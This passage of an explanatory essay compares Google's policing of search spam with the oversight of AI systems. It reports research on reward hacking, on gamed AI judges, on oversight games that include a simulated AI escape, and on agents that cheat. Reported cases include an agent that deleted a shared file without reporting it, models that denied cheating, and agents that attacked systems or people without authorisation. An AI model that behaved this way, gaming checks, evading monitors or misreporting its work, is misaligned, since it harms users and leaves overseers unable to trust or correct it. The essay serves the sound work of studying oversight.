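The change may also leave owners unable to contest some decisions. Google can separate a section without a manual action, which leaves the owner with no notice to answer and nothing to take to mediation. If Google came to rely on automatic separation in Europe, publishers would face milder penalties but have fewer ways to contest them.

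Researchers could measure the effect of a manual action because the same page can now rank differently in Berlin and Boston. They would compare how a penalised page's position changed in each city after 30 August, and do the same for similar pages without penalties. They would have to allow for other differences, including separate changes Google made to its European results at about the same time.

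### Google's own interests

Google made those other changes because of a second case. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google ranked several of its own services, including shopping, flights, hotels, maps and translation, more favourably than similar services from other companies. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

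The decision is the strongest evidence that Google's search results have favoured its own business. But it concerns how Google displays and ranks its own services, not how it identifies spam, and its finding does not cover AI Overviews. Google argued that it had already complied. When it introduced the required changes in September, it warned that they made search worse, but *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

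Google's advertising business gives it conflicting incentives in dealing with spam. Google earns money from adverts on other people's websites, so removing a spam site that carries them can reduce its income. It also sells adverts on its own results pages, and would earn less from these if spam drove people away from its search engine. Advertising on results pages is the much larger business, so Google probably has little to gain from protecting spam sites.

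Google may have a stronger incentive to keep readers away from good independent sites. A reader who chooses a purifier from Google's shopping listings doesn't need HouseFresh's review. HouseFresh suspects that advertising goals began to shape search after Google's head of advertising took over Search in June 2020. The timing alone is weak evidence, because spam and Google's methods also changed in the following years.

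AI answers create a similar conflict, because Google ranks pages and also uses them to write answers that can make visiting them unnecessary. While Google's staff apologised for the lost traffic at the October 2024 meeting, Nate Hake, a travel publisher who was there, listened through an earbud to the company's earnings call, where its chief executive was telling investors about plans to expand AI summaries.

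The European Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google's AI answers in December 2025 (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* explains that the Commission is concerned that publishers can't refuse to let Google use their pages in AI answers without losing access to Search. That dependence would give Google considerable power over publishers even if its spam filters were impartial.

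No published evidence shows that Google demoted sites because they competed with its adverts or AI answers. Its motives are hard to infer from the penalties. Google may have lost advertising income when Forbes Advisor fell in the rankings, which suggests that it put search quality first, but the fall also removed a competitor to Google's own shopping results.

A better test would compare sites of similar quality, age and popularity, some of which compete directly with a Google service. If the competing sites fell in the rankings more often after an update, that would suggest bias, though Google might have changed its treatment of the whole subject for other reasons. To show intent, investigators would need Google's internal records of proposed ranking changes, including each change's measured effects on search quality and revenue, and Google's reasons for approving or rejecting it.

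## Where the comparison with supervising AI systems holds and fails

Investigators would need Google's internal records to learn why it changed a ranking. An AI developer has such records for its own models, because it chose the training objective and keeps the logs. Developers still share a basic difficulty with search engines, because a model in training adapts to whatever scores it, as spammers adapt to ranking systems.

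### Training a model against a score

Developers commonly train language models on the scores of a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising too heavily for such scores. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

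As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy's score kept improving. In the simplest version, the language model writes several answers and the proxy picks the best one. The change in the gold score is then roughly

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants the researchers estimated. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β.

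Larger language models over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. Penalising divergence from the original model, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

This is the harmful form of Goodhart's law, and it affects search rankings as well as reward models. But a developer with enough reliable human judgements to find the peak can stop training near it, whereas Google can't tell publishers to stop optimising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of human preference data to the analysis, which suggests that a developer who collects more of it can safely train for longer.

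Keyword stuffing also has a close counterpart in AI supervision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the scores a language-model judge gave the agent's explanations. The judge gave too much weight to certain terms, and the new instructions made every explanation open with a stock passage full of them. The passage raised the scores without adding meaning or breaking any rule.

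The same study shows that developers can easily overrate a judge. Its judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, the judge matched the labels on 16 of the other 39.

### Weaker overseers and stronger models

Developers may soon have to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. They had many language models play both roles and gave each model an Elo rating, the system chess players use, for each role. With ratings G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

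p = 1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)]

The Guard has a 50% chance of success when the two ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public leaderboard. The table's last column gives the Guard's calculated chance of success when the strongest Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

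| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

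These figures allow for a chain of oversight, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so three steps with an 80% success rate each would succeed together only 51% of the time.

The differences between the games matter more than the exact percentages, which come from fitted lines and artificial tasks. Engels and colleagues concede that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that real debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. In Backdoor Code, the stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues advise choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees. Search engines do something similar when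 they rely on signals that are harder for spammers to produce than for honest publishers.

A more capable judge can also be harder to fool. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training quickly learned to get wrong answers past small AI judges, but GPT-4o, a larger model, resisted these attempts. These tests covered formal reasoning, where a judge can check the steps, whereas a judge has less to check in a travel guide or a business plan.

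### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

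OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. Small differences between the best models mean little, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for one scenario to explain, so how developers build and train their models probably makes a big difference.

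Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data, much as Google hides its thresholds. The published scores still give developers a target, and models may improve on this test faster than they do elsewhere.

Rates of reward hacking are hard to compare across tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them because the term covers several kinds of behaviour, from exploiting a learned score to tampering with the test itself. On one benchmark it cites, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. This difference fits the idea that rewards encourage cheating, but it comes from only one family of models.

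Testers also need to know when an agent has cheated, and the agent may not tell them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The US standards institute, NIST, used an AI tool to search records of earlier tests for cheating and had people confirm each case. Human confirmation protects against false accusations, but NIST accepts that the tool may have missed some cases.

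*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting loopholes in coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This gives developers ground truth that search engines mostly lack, but only about the planted loopholes.

### A company that doubled its code output

The volume formula predicts trouble when output grows faster than checking improves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Among the 802 developers studied, the monthly average of proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

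Checking kept up in the sense that quality did not visibly collapse. But the company's total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Given the growth in volume, this means the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

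The steady reversal rate is therefore limited evidence that AI review works. Engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were looking. He et al. rule out a sudden drop in quality but not hidden defects. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

Broader evidence also shows people checking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on the others. Longer changes could explain some of this fall, since reviewers may not need to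 comment more when the extra code is routine.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties of higher volume. Its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to check.

### What a developer controls

So far, the comparison holds fairly well. The table lists the main differences and whether each makes AI oversight easier or harder than policing search results.

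| Feature | Web search | AI oversight | Effect on AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the generator | Spammers are outsiders | The developer trains, tests and can stop the model | Easier |
| Feedback from the filter | A demotion tells the spammer what failed | The developer can keep a monitor's verdicts out of training | Easier, with discipline |
| Cost of a miss | Usually small and reversible | Sometimes permanent | Harder |
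| Cost of a false alarm | An honest owner may lose a business | Often a short delay | Easier |
| Aims | Mostly money | Uncertain | Mostly harder |
| Independence | Many separate spammers | Many copies of one model | Both |

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides AI oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Google has no equivalent of the audit, because a search engine only sees a spammer's work after publication.

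Such an audit can give a useful warning. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested the OpenAI model in cybersecurity exercises before its release. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The rate in real use could differ, but search engines have no equivalent test because they cannot run a spammer's next campaign in a simulation.

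Developers can also look for reward hacking during training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes monitoring the reward model's internal representations for signs that the model in training has begun to exploit the reward model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, which of an AI judge's weaknesses a model will find.

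An AI developer can stop training if tests go badly. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes Anthropic's account of pausing some of its training environments while it built a new classifier to monitor them. Most training has since resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them.

Anthropic designed that classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. If a developer trains a model on a monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving better, just as spammers learn from demotions. Google can't avoid this, because demoting a site also gives the spammer information. A developer can keep one monitor entirely separate from training and use it only for measurement, but the developer then has to resist training on the failures that monitor finds.

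Developers' control over their models is also limited, because once they publish a model's weights, anyone can run or retrain it without their permission. Monitors also become less reliable as new models come out, like the detector that missed whole websites from newer models, so developers need to retest them on each release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

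### Harm that nobody can undo

Search engines tolerate some missed spam. A spam page that survives for a week wastes some readers' time, but Google can remove it later. Google can also restore a site it demoted by mistake, though the owner may have lost a great deal by then. But an AI agent can delete the only copy of a file or send a private document to a stranger, and a later correction won't undo the harm.

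Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. Of 3,607 reports, 17.2% involved destructive actions, and 3.4% described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model assigned the categories, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. The collection also doesn't count successful tasks, so these figures can't give a rate of harm. They do show that most of the reported damage was negligible or recoverable.

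A catch rate that is good enough for search can be inadequate for agents. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which would cause permanent harm. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions would still miss about one every ten days. That is about 36 a year, which could ruin the company, whereas nobody would notice 36 extra spam pages a year in Google's results.

The low base rate also makes most alarms false. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day for every ten real ones. Checking them at a minute each takes about 17 hours. A false alarm does less harm here than in search, because a person can approve the action and the agent can carry on, whereas HouseFresh lost most of its readers for months.

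A monitor that aims to prevent permanent harm has to act before the agent does, while Google can wait for more evidence about a suspicious site. Developers can gain some of that time by making actions reversible, for example by keeping backups and having agents prepare drafts that a person sends. Code is well suited to this, which may be one reason the company that doubled its output had no obvious disaster.

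Tests themselves can cause harm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute paused its riskiest tests only after the agents had acted, and it restricted internet access before resuming most of them.

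### Uncertain aims

Most spammers want money, so a search engine can predict much of what they will do and make it unprofitable. Developers don't know exactly what training has taught a model to pursue, so they have no equally dependable way to deter it, which makes AI oversight harder.

Training can also spread a fault in a way that has no clear parallel in search. A weak search filter lets through pages from spammers who already wanted to deceive, but a weak grader in training may help to create a worse model. A model that learns to exploit a careless test may become less trustworthy on other tasks. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

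But many AI failures involve no attempt to deceive. In the collection of user complaints, 43.4% of reports were about overeagerness, such as an agent doing more than its user asked, and only 6.0% were about reward hacking. Users notice an overeager agent more easily than a dishonest one, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, an agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't hide it, and ordinary tests and permissions can catch many of these mistakes.

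Better filters can attract new spammers, because the spam pages that survive have fewer competitors and become more valuable. This is another difference from supervising AI agents, where the developer decides how many agents to run and a stricter monitor doesn't increase that number.

### Copies that fail together

Spammers often copy one another, but they still use different methods and make different mistakes. A thousand AI agents may all be copies of one model, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about one agent fails each day, and a small team can handle that. If all the agents fail in the same rare situation and meet it together, there are no failures for years and then a thousand in one day. The average number of failures is the same, but a small team could not handle a thousand at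 once.

A monitor from the same model family as the system it supervises may share the fault, as language-model judges can share preferences with the models they judge. Several copies of that monitor would then add little protection.

Copies also make oversight easier in some ways, because testers can run one copy thousands of times to learn about all of them, and one fix can be applied to every copy. Google has to find each spammer separately, and even cluster review works only when Google can establish which spammers are connected.

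Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Of the agents that then saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

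Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer rejected one, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem that had no submissions yet. There, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the earlier problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose record on the earlier problem had been empty.

Publishers likewise copy whatever ranks first. But a spam page loses most of its audience when Google removes it from search results, while a rejected cheat may remain in a team's shared record. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat isn't enough once other agents have seen it. An overseer should therefore hide rejected work from other agents as well as refuse it.

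### Published arguments about the comparison

Few authors have compared search spam with AI oversight directly, but several have made relevant arguments. In 2021, Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform regulation, wrote that platforms reward a behaviour until businesses become too good at it and then punish it. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Paul Haahr, a Google engineer, replied that this process is evolutionary and that intent hardly matters: "it happens because certain behaviors are rewarded". His argument about websites applies even better to a model in training, which may not intend to cheat when its behaviour first changes.

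The paper on *CHASE*, the simulation of publishers competing for rank, cites research on both reward models and web spam, which concern the same kind of optimisation. 150sec makes a similar case from email, where spammers first learned to evade filters and later to corrupt the filters' training data. It describes that contest as an early stress test for machine learning whose lessons still apply to AI.

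*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that training a model on human or AI feedback makes the evaluator the target of optimisation. One example is Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its developers added mechanisms to keep its messages consistent with its plans, but Cicero sometimes didn't reply when an honest answer would have revealed a coming betrayal. The paper concludes that oversight may need automated defences that keep adapting, which is how Google already handles spam.

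The main argument against using search as a model is that a search engine only filters finished work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that filtering isn't always enough for AI. It constructs language models for which no efficient outside filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and finds settings in which filtering the output is also computationally infeasible. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, so filters may still work well on the models people use. But a developer who needs a guarantee would also have to consider how it trains the model and what it allows the model to do.
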